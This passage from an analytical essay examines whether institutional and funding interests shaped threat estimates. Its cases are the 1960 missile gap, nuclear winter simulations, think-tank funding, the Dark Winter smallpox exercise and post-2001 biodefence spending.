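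Some of the details fit less well. The State Department's intelligence chief also had no missile programme to promote, yet in February 1960 he sided with the Air Force in expecting a number near the top of the 140–200 range, and in August he put the Soviet programme higher than the CIA director did. It is also unclear that the Army and Navy gained from a low count. The U.S. Navy's *Trends and Feelings on Future Army, Navy and Air Force Programs* (1960), a letter to senior officers, opens its list of disputed programmes with Nike Zeus, the Army's proposed defence against ballistic missiles. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the case for Nike Zeus and for the Navy's missile submarines, which were much harder to hit than airfields. Perhaps both services cared more about keeping money away from the Air Force, but that explanation is easier to come up with after seeing their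 estimates.

The differences between agencies were also small compared with the error they shared. In 1960 the Air Force forecast 200 missiles for mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. These forecasts were about fifty, thirty-seven and twelve times too high. If we treat the CIA as disinterested, the Air Force's figure was only a third higher than a disinterested one. Self-interest could explain that difference, and the larger one in the forecasts for 1963, but hardly the CIA's own error. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they may have had a motive too.

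Lower-ranking analysts sometimes agreed where their chiefs did not. In the National Security Agency's (NSA) *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an unnamed participant recalls that a group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and NSA met in February 1960 to review the Air Force's evidence. By April it had concluded that the test range was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. A permanent group under an Air Force major then reviewed about six suspected locations a day. The participant, who sat on this second group, thought its members had put their agencies' positions aside. He was praising his own colleagues two decades later, but his account is plausible, because a service's outlook is less likely to affect whether analysts think there is a launcher at a particular railway junction than how many launchers they expect the Soviets to want in 1963.

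### The British comparison

British intelligence is the closest thing to a comparison group in this episode. Its analysts worked from very similar, and perhaps the same, raw material, but had no stake in the US defence budget. Their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than the American ones.

But British estimates of the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Europe were relatively poor for most of the period, while American estimates were good. In February 1960 the Americans forecast 250 medium-range launchers for mid-1961, and the Air Force recorded no dissent on that figure. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) estimated, with much better evidence, that there were 250–300.

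American analysts badly misjudged the missiles that mattered most to their own services' budgets and were about right on the others. This pattern is consistent with money influencing them, but also with their knowing more about the shorter-range missiles. By the end of 1957 they had detected at least 300 test firings of short- and medium-range missiles and only a handful of the long-range rocket. Assumptions about Soviet priorities also mattered. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a Soviet military obsessed with the areas along its borders, which would want missiles that could reach Germany before ones that could reach the United States. British and American analysts started from different assumptions, and both establishments were somewhat conservative. Their different assumptions could explain the British results even if budgets had no influence.

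### The estimators' defence

The main defence comes from Stoertz, in his talking paper and a later interview for the WGBH television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. The two accounts are not independent of each other, since both come from him, and he took part in the work he was defending.

In the talking paper he blamed the overestimates mainly on Soviet secrecy. The U-2 spy plane could photograph only parts of the vast country, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. Analysts therefore did not treat the lack of evidence for deployed missiles as proof that there were none. Sputnik and Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles also impressed them, and they supposed that Moscow had cut back its bombers to pay for ICBMs. Nobody had yet deployed an ICBM force, so they underestimated how hard it would be.

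Stoertz also wrote that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, had said much the same in a draft briefing of February 1961. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" but felt the missile was too important for analysts to stay silent. Demand from defence planners can thus produce a confident-looking number even if nobody cares whether it is high or low.

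Worst-case assumptions made the gap look larger. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviets could build. Thielmann points out that politicians compared these with how many the United States planned to build, a kind of comparison that will usually make a country appear to be behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, he said the real number mattered less than what Americans believed.

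The timing of the split is Stoertz's best argument that budgets did not simply dictate the figures. If they had, the services should have disagreed from the start, when there was most money to win. But he remembered the agencies as "pretty much all on board" with the first estimates after Sputnik, and diverging only around the end of 1959. The December 1957 estimate supports him, since the Army's dissents in it concern the missile's range and engines. By 1959 there had been long pauses in the Soviet tests, and some failures. The CIA concluded that there was no crash programme. The Air Force thought the Soviets had paused to prepare for deployment, while the Army and Navy took the lack of evidence to mean that little or nothing was there.

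This rules out a crude version of the accusation, but interests may still affect how quickly people give up a convenient belief. Stoertz himself thought the Air Force had held on to its first estimate for too long. He attributed this to Strategic Air Command officers' conviction that any great power would sensibly build a large strike force. That would be a form of researcher allegiance, but the Air Force had trained and promoted these officers, so their belief is hard to separate from its interests.

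Bird and Bird, whose study the CIA published, list "biased analysis" among the causes of the missile gap, alongside Soviet secrecy and deception. Stoertz's talking paper contains nothing comparable.

### Who gained from the gap

The Democrats gained most visibly. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that Dwight Eisenhower's Republican administration had let the country fall behind, and in October he said on television that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us". Day shows that Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, so he was not simply ignorant of the intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the two countries compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Even the secret figures were far too high in July 1960, so an honest summary would still have alarmed people.

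Thielmann writes that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to the administration's. If so, Kennedy was choosing among the available forecasts. Thielmann finds it hard to draw firm conclusions about motives, but he is confident that the Air Force and the Democrats both benefited. Thielmann's employer campaigns for arms control and can use a story about exaggerated threats to support its case.

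The contractors had a more direct interest. Thomas Lanphier worked for General Dynamics, which made Atlas, the first American ICBM. He and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, told Dulles that the Soviets had run more missile tests than his staff had reported. The CIA investigated and found no additional tests. Stoertz conceded "a certain amount of vested interest" but believed both men were sincere.

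The administration wanted to hold down spending, and when the forecasts fell in early 1960, its spokesmen used them to argue that existing programmes were adequate. Symington accused it of doctoring the intelligence to balance the budget. Stoertz denied that the analysts had considered budgets. Even the reduced forecast was still dozens of times too high, so it is hard to believe that anyone had cut it to save money.

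### How the gap closed

The United States recovered its first spy-satellite photographs in August 1960, and during 1961 the satellites covered much of the territory that the U-2 had missed. Analysts found that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so they knew what to look for. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev had been exaggerating.

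In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. Nineteen months earlier, they had put the figure for mid-1961 at 140–200. They now thought the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to be practical, and to wait for a better model. Thielmann notes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

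The Air Force alone dissented, with a figure of about 50. That was far below its earlier 200, but still at least twice the number that everyone else accepted after seeing the same new evidence. According to Stoertz, Air Force analysts kept arguing that a launcher could look like anything and that hundreds might be hidden. This dissent is better evidence of a service bias than the 1960 forecasts are, because by the time of the dissent the agencies had photographs of more than half of the most likely deployment areas and had far less to guess about.

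### The theory of threat inflation

Political scientists have tried to explain episodes like this one in general terms. Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* defines threat inflation as efforts by elites to raise concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". It compares four explanations. Realists look to the balance of power between states, while others look to domestic politics, psychology, or the shared ideas through which a society interprets danger. The book deals mainly with the Iraq war of 2003, and its contributors disagree even about that case.

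Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible
- worst-case claims about many unrelated matters at once
- double standards in weighing intelligence
- circular arguments, such as inferring Saddam Hussein's weapons from his hostility and his hostility from his weapons

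Kaufmann argues that the Bush administration's case against Iraq showed all four. The Air Force's case in 1960 is less clear. Its forecast of 185 Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was within the joint estimate's range. Its forecasts were high for both bombers and missiles, but both followed from its belief that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority". The closest match is on double standards, because the Air Force treated Soviet tests as a sign of a large force and the pauses between them as a sign of deployment. Kaufmann also blames senior officials for misusing the intelligence on Iraq, whereas in 1960 the intelligence itself was wrong.

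In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman argues that threats get inflated because many taxpayers share the cost of a defence programme while a few organisations get most of the benefit. Suppose a missile programme costs $1 billion and there are 100 million taxpayers. Each pays $10, and nobody will spend a month studying Soviet missiles to save $10. But the company that might win the contract and the service that would operate the missiles will both pay for such a study. So most of the people who inform the public about the danger will be people who gain from the programme.

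Older theorists of interest groups expected rivals to correct each other, so that if the Army exaggerated a threat, the Air Force would expose the exaggeration to protect its own funds. In 1960 the Army and Navy did offer lower numbers, but in top-secret footnotes that voters could not read. Friedman thinks this check has weakened. Each service has received about the same share of the defence budget since the Kennedy years, so it gains more from a bigger total than from attacking another service's claims.

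Supporters of the psychological explanation would say that people can misjudge a danger without gaining from it. Friedman replies that scholars diagnose misperception too readily because doing so makes their expertise look useful. He accepts that people often act against their interests, and that it can be hard to tell an inflated threat from a prudent warning. He also argues that think-tank analysts avoid offending their sponsors. His own chapter was unlikely to offend Cato, a libertarian institute that favours lower military spending.

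Thrall and Cramer's definition is hard to apply even in hindsight. It requires a disinterested analysis for comparison, and the best candidate in 1960 was the CIA's estimate, which was about thirty-seven times too high. Compared with that estimate, the Air Force inflated the Soviet threat only slightly.

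## Nuclear winter and who paid for the estimates

No one can check an estimate of how many people would starve after a nuclear war unless one happens, whereas satellite photographs eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The number who would starve depends largely on nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests worldwide. University scientists, some with grants from donors who worry about global catastrophes, have mostly found severe cooling. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, have found very little.

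### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion starts fires, and the blast starts more by breaking things such as gas lines. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side and burns nearly everything beneath it. Fuel that burns without enough oxygen gives off soot, which is mostly black carbon.

The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. Most weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which extends up to about 7 km near the poles and 16–20 km near the equator. Soot there usually lasts about a week before rain washes it out. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the globe. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts the soot higher. *Potential Environmental Effects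 of Nuclear War* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes smoke from Australian wildfires that rose this way from 14 to 30 km in early 2020.

When less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops and frosts shorten the growing season. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) describes a 2014 simulation by Michael Mills and colleagues in which killing frosts cut the season by up to 40 days in the world's farming regions. The number of people who would starve also depends on food stocks and trade, which are probably harder to predict than the weather.

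### How nuclear winter reached the public

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning forests could darken half of the Northern Hemisphere. Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added the smoke from cities in a study known by their initials, TTAPS. According to the National Academies' summary, their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war that produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. Temperatures in the middle of the northern continents fell by about 35°C, although the team expected the oceans to reduce this cooling by 30%.

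Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter, described the findings on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The technical paper did not appear in Science until 23 December. In between, the scientists presented their work at a conference in Washington, and foundations helped to pay for the publicity. Critics thought the paper should have come before the publicity. In the team's defence, other scientists had already examined a draft at a closed meeting that April.

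The foundations' money can explain why so many people heard of nuclear winter, but not the 35°C estimate, because the team had reached it before the publicity began. Three of the team's five members worked at a NASA research centre and Turco worked for a defence consultancy, so these four hardly depended on the peace movement for a living.

Their opponents had interests too. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another designer of nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that a war might cool the climate, but he argued that the uncertainties were too great to tell. Sagan's conclusion was awkward for Livermore, which was benefiting from President Reagan's military build-up. If even a successful first strike would freeze the attacker's own crops, there was less reason to pay for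 the weapons to carry one out. Funders could also discourage the research. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) cites historical work showing that NATO administrators agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for such studies.

The estimate soon came down anyway. The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported results from a three-dimensional model in which winds could carry heat from the oceans to the land. Its much milder cooling became known as "nuclear autumn". They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions very improbable but still expected serious harm to farming. In 1985 a National Research Council study had already estimated that 180 million tonnes of smoke would cause cooling of 10–20°C.

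Thompson and Schneider worked at a civilian centre and had no weapons programme to protect. They lowered the estimate within three years, while the higher one was still drawing a lot of attention to their field. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that climate scientists were exaggerating the danger for their own benefit.

### The same war in three simulations

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. Scientists at two weapons laboratories later simulated the same war, so the results are unusually easy to compare.

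Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues including Toon and Turco put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere of their model. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it into the stratosphere. The global average temperature fell by up to 1.25°C, rainfall fell by about 10%, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues did the research for *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) at Los Alamos. The US Department of Energy and its weapons branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), sponsored it. The team simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of smoke. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes rose above 12 km, which the team took as the approximate top of the weather. Rain removed most of the rest, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

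Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Livermore, also funded by the NNSA, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* in 2020. They found that the climate effect depended on how much fuel burned. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot quickly disappeared and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, by 1–1.5°C according to the popular science site ZME Science. The soot's effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8–15 in earlier simulations.

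| Simulation | Fuel (g/cm²) | Soot | Peak global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues | 12.6–94.5 in the 50 main target cities | 5 million tonnes in the upper troposphere | 1.25°C |
| Reisner and colleagues | 0.91 | 3.7 million tonnes, with 0.20–0.24 million above 12 km | Small, and undetectable after 5 years |
| Wagman and colleagues, little fuel | 1 | Depends on fuel; rain soon removes it | None |
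| Wagman and colleagues, much fuel | 16 | Depends on fuel; some reaches the stratosphere | 1–1.5°C |

A rough calculation shows how much the soot total depends on fuel density. The Livermore fires had a radius of 2 km, so 100 of them would burn about 200 million tonnes of fuel at 16 grams per square centimetre. If 2.5% of that became soot (an assumption chosen for illustration), the total would be 5 million tonnes, the same amount that Robock's team used. At 1 gram per square centimetre, it would be 0.3 million tonnes.

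The climate models give similar results. When the Los Alamos team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Robock had used, their model showed cooling of up to 2°C. The dispute is therefore about whether the cities would send that much soot that high in the first few hours.

### What the modellers assumed

Experience from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The Los Alamos team modelled a suburb of Atlanta with 0.91 grams, and Robock's group calculated that the area under the bomb, which included a country club, had only 0.14. Hess explains that the team chose Atlanta because they had good data for it and because, as employees of a weapons laboratory, they were reluctant to treat a foreign city as a target. Their employer therefore probably affected the estimate through diplomatic caution, and nobody has shown that the laboratory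 wanted a low number.

Robock's group also had weak data. Toon and his colleagues estimated the fuel in Indian and Pakistani cities from population density and figures for rich countries, which they halved. They also assumed that every bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as the Hiroshima bomb did. But the Nagasaki bomb did not cause a firestorm, and its fire covered only about a quarter of that area. If half of the 100 bombs did not start a firestorm, and their fires sent up no lasting soot, the estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot would fall to 2.5 million.

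The amount of fuel is uncertain even for Hamburg, which burned in 1943. A 1986 simulation of the firestorm used about 2.6 grams per square centimetre (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020, *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*). Toon's group estimated 12–47 grams, depending on the block.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in South Asian cities, where concrete buildings would collapse and smother the flames. They also ran the model again with more fuel. Raising the fuel from about 1 gram to 4 roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. Robock's group had objected that the original simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas the wartime fires burned for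 hours. Reisner's Los Alamos team replied that fine fuels, such as paper, burn first and send up most of the soot that can reach a great height.

One of the Los Alamos team's assumptions made the danger look larger. The team assumed that all the carbon in the fuel became soot, which by their own account overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100. A laboratory trying to play down the danger is unlikely to have made that assumption.

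The Los Alamos team's treatment of moisture is harder to defend. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which helps a plume rise, but the team simulated a dry atmosphere. Redfern and colleagues, including Toon, found that moisture affected the height of the smoke more than wind did, a result that suited Toon's side of the argument. Tarshish and Romps are a better comparison because they worked at Berkeley with National Science Foundation money and belonged to neither camp. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022), they found that dry firestorm plumes had at most half the extra warmth needed to reach the stratosphere, while moist plumes got there. Similarly, when the Livermore team switched off the heat from condensation, the soot collected at about 8 km instead of 15 km.

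The Los Alamos team accepted that moisture needed more research but pointed out that a wet plume also produces rain, which removes soot. On present evidence, they were probably wrong to leave moisture out. That doesn't settle whether Indian and Pakistani cities would burn in firestorms, which matters at least as much.

### What the funding can explain

People who worry about catastrophes have helped fund Robock and Toon's project. Slides by Bardeen, Toon and colleagues (2019) name the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving, as its funder. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, has also given it grants.

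The dates are evidence against the idea that these grants raised the estimate. Toon had been finding severe cooling since 1983, and the estimate of 1.25°C of cooling from a war between India and Pakistan dates from 2007, before Open Philanthropy existed. In 2020, Redfern and colleagues still gave 1.25°C for a war of that size, citing a 2019 paper by Toon's group. The unchanged figure is only weak evidence that the grants had no effect on it, because the group may have reused the old number without recalculating it. But it looks as though a worried funder chose scientists who had already reached a worrying result. The grants then paid for more papers, so the high estimate reached more people.

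Belief could have shaped the work without any payment. Robock campaigns for nuclear disarmament, and Toon has defended the hypothesis for four decades. But Robock has also published a result that did little to support his case. In 2018 he and Brian Zambri looked for a climate effect from the cities that burned in the Second World War. They expected 0.1–0.2°C of cooling but could not separate it from natural variation. An effect that small would be hard to see even if the theory were right, so their result doesn't refute it.

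Ross argues that scientists have split by employer, with those at universities and civilian agencies finding a severe effect and those at weapons laboratories playing it down. His article appeared in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which takes a side in this dispute. The pattern fits Los Alamos but not Livermore, which found that fires in dense cities would produce cooling close to Robock's estimate. Ross also complains that weapons scientists do not collaborate with civilian ones, but Hess records that Reisner gave a seminar at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in November 2019 and asked the climate scientists for help reducing the uncertainties.

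Three research groups are far too few to measure a funding effect like the one in drug trials. But outsiders can trace most of the groups' disagreement to particular inputs, and researchers could check those inputs regardless of who paid for the original work, for instance by surveying the combustible material in Karachi.

### The National Academies and the United Nations

Congress asked for an independent review of the evidence, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. Their committee heard from Robock and Toon and from scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore. It did no modelling of its own and did not say which group was right.

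Some of the National Academies' criticisms apply to the researchers who found severe cooling. Its committee noted that many earlier studies imagined wars with tens of thousands of warheads, that some assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal when about half was more likely, and that most work on the oceans considered only attacks on cities full of fuel. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, a trade-press report, focused on the call for less attention to extreme cases. But the committee also wanted plume models to include moisture and clouds, which the Los Alamos simulation lacked. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming.

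The committee had less at stake than either camp, but it was not wholly disinterested, because the National Academies did the study under a contract with the NNSA. The report did not endorse Los Alamos's low estimate, if that was what the agency hoped for. But it mostly stresses uncertainty, which resembles what Teller said in the 1980s and is easy to accept for a government that would rather not change its nuclear strategy. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027, and according to Ross, it will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

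### Who pays for nuclear policy research

Climate modellers estimate what a nuclear war would do, while think tanks advise governments on how to avoid one or prepare for it. Egeland and Pelopidas checked whether 45 of the world's leading foreign policy and defence think tanks received money from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They found company money at 58% of them, government money at 91% and both at 56%.

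They conclude that every think tank in the sample took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages work out to 42 of the 45, or 93%, which better fits the "effectively all" in their abstract. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the top-ranked defence think tank, disclosed at least $1.57 million from 11 such companies in a single year.

In 2020 and 2021 they also interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. The analysts described direct censorship as rare, though one said a donor's pressure had ended a research project. All but one or two of the nine admitted to censoring themselves. One answered "all the time" when asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it. A grant manager at a weapons contractor said the company hoped recipients would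 think twice before contradicting its interests.

Egeland and Pelopidas think that selection, which they call filtering, matters more than either. Most of the money in this field comes from governments and companies that want to keep nuclear weapons, so one would expect filtering to favour reassuring views of deterrence. The usual accusation, by contrast, is that money pushes catastrophe estimates up.

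The study has serious limits. Interviews with thirteen people, some of them recommended by other interviewees, can show that these pressures exist but not how common they are. The definition of an interested government covers every NATO member, so even a modest grant from Denmark counts as interested funding. The researchers often could not tell whether a donation had supported a nuclear project. They also left out funding from supporters of disarmament, which they believed was tiny by comparison, and they didn't test whether think tanks with more funding from interested parties reached different conclusions. Egeland and Pelopidas belong to a research programme that refuses such funding, which makes them less dependent on those donors but also gives them a reason to think that refusing it matters.

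### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

Most large American foundations lost interest in security policy after the Cold War, when the danger seemed to be receding. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, which by Ord's account provided nearly half the field's money, announced that it would leave too.

This time, according to Ross, the likelihood of nuclear war was rising steeply, beginning with the American crisis with North Korea in 2017. By 2021 the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight than ever before. If alarming statements reliably brought in grants, researchers should have had a good chance of getting one then.

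MacArthur gave a lack of impact as its reason for withdrawing. Donors want to believe that their grants will achieve something, and they may doubt this if experts report after decades of funding that the danger is greater than ever. Egeland and Pelopidas expected the withdrawal to give weapons companies and governments more influence over the field. If they were right, an analyst who had lost a MacArthur grant and wanted to keep working on nuclear policy would have had more reason to please funders who defend deterrence, and less to gain from warning about the danger.

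## Bioterrorism spending after the 2001 anthrax letters

Donors left nuclear policy while the danger was growing, whereas Congress sharply increased spending on defences against biological weapons after an attack. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), counts 22 people infected and five killed. Within four years the government had raised civilian biodefence spending about eighteenfold. Some experts had warned of something much worse than anthrax letters, and critics accused them of exaggerating.

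### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, three months before the letters, former officials acted out a smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits the idea to John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and most of the design to Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and two colleagues from another institute. In 13 simulated days the disease spread to 25 states and 15 other countries. According to a critical column on Fox News, 24 patients in Oklahoma City became three million cases within two months.

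The players had no say in how fast the disease spread. *Dark Winter* (2001), the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, explains that the organisers gave them briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video clips. These were based on the assumption that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. Duffy, writing for the magazine Backwoods Home, lists this assumption and another, that only 20% of Americans were still immune.

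*Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* defines the basic reproduction number as the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. Published values for smallpox vary. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used 3 in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*. A Japanese study, *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan*, used 6.87, taken from an earlier range of 4.52 to 10.1.

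Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and nobody vaccinates or isolates anyone. Each round of infection multiplies the new cases by the reproduction number R, so the fourth round adds 100 × R⁴ cases.

| Infections per case | Who used it | New cases in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues | 8,100 |
| 4.52 | Low end of the earlier range | about 42,000 |
| 6.87 | The Japanese study | about 223,000 |
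| 10 | Dark Winter | 1,000,000 |

Raising R from 3 to 10 makes the fourth round of infections more than 120 times as large. It also increases the amount of vaccine a country needs, because stopping the spread requires a share of 1 − 1/R of people to be immune, which is 67% if R is 3 and 90% if R is 10.

Dark Winter's figure was therefore at the top of the published range. The organisers say that European outbreaks before eradication showed patients could infect 10 to 20 others. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of post-war outbreaks in Europe and North America, concentrates on the first round of infection because much of the spread in an attack could happen before anyone recognised the disease. That is a reasonable argument for looking at such outbreaks.

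Once doctors recognise the disease, though, they isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. In one of Meltzer's scenarios, health workers quarantine 25% of the patients with symptoms each day and vaccination cuts transmission by a third. The outbreak then ends within a year, after about 4,200 cases. To reach millions of cases, each patient would have to infect close to 10 others for several rounds of transmission.

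The designers could answer that they were writing a drill. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, say its purpose was to examine the challenges that senior policymakers would face, and a drill in which the outbreak ended quickly would not have taught them much. But people may remember the drill's three million cases as a forecast. Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine, reports that Vice President Dick Cheney watched tapes of the drill soon after the 11 September attacks and asked for a briefing.

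In December 2002 the administration announced plans to vaccinate some 10 million health, emergency and military personnel against smallpox, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*. Only about 40,000 civilian health workers volunteered. The vaccine has serious side effects, so people could refuse it and still think an attack was possible. Still, people who would have faced the side effects themselves acted as if the risk of an attack was small.

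### What the government spent

The table gives spending in billions of dollars. The figures that include military programmes come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. The civilian figures from 2006 onwards and the Project BioShield figures come from Sell and Watson (2013), *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*. The American fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

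| Fiscal year | Including military | Civilian only | BioShield allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 0.4 | – |
| 2002 | 5.0 | – | – |
| 2003 | 5.6 | – | – |
| 2004 | 7.2 | – | 0.9 |
| 2005 | – | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | – | 5.8 | – |
| 2007 | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2008 | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2009 | – | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | – | 5.7 | – |
| 2011 | – | 5.7 | – |
| 2012 | – | 5.6 | – |
| 2013 (estimate) | – | 5.9 | – |
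| 2014 (request) | – | 6.7 | 0.25 |

BioShield was a ten-year, $5.6 billion fund for buying vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without it, companies had little reason to develop these products, since nobody but the government would buy many of them. The fund accounts for the peaks in 2005 and 2009, although the government spent the money over several years.

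The civilian total for 2001–2014 was $78.8 billion, of which only $13.9 billion went to programmes with no purpose except biodefence. The rest also paid for other work, such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infections. Perhaps the government spent much less on bioterrorism than the total suggests, or agencies had learned that the word "biodefence" helped to get a budget through Congress, or both. Sell and Watson worked at the successor to the Johns Hopkins centre that helped design Dark Winter, so their employer had an interest in showing that the money had other benefits.

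### The forecasts and what happened

Senator Richard Lugar had worked with Nunn on the 1991 law that paid to secure Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported that their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with many deaths was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The medians for a nuclear attack were the same. For a radiological attack, in which a "dirty bomb" contaminates a large part of a city, they were 25% and 40%.

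Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He had chosen people whose opinions he respected, including Nunn, Hamre and James Woolsey, who had played the director of central intelligence in Dark Winter. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their country spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none thought it spent too much. More than a quarter named Lugar's own programme, or one of its aims, as the top priority. The selection is obvious, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed a figure to please him.

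He also wrote that the combined risk of an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon, chemical ones included, was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), who re-analysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not work out where these numbers came from. One possibility is simple. If you treat the four median risks as independent, the five-year chance of at least one attack is

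1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) ≈ 48%

and the same sum for ten years gives 67%. Those are close to Lugar's figures, although he had said in the same paragraph that the risks were not independent and that nobody should combine them this way.

Booker and colleagues wrote that none of the attacks in the survey had occurred by 2024. Whether that discredits the experts depends on which estimate is used. If an attack has probability p in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance of n periods in a row without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ.

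| Lugar's five-year estimate | Chance of one quiet period | Chance of four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, 10% | 90% | 66% |
| Radiological attack, 25% | 75% | 32% |
| Any of the four, 50% | 50% | 6% |

We should therefore expect twenty quiet years if the median biological estimate was right, but they are strong evidence against the combined one. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to hold up. This misread the estimates, because the median respondent thought each kind of attack would probably not happen. Booker and colleagues are also too harsh in concluding that nearly all good forecasters should have stayed below 10%. If 15% had been the correct estimate, four five-year periods in a row would still be quiet about half the time.

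Across the eight questions about attacks, 12% of the responses fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighboring band. Many people probably wrote "50%". Some of them may have meant that they had no idea, which would raise the average even if nobody was trying to frighten anyone.

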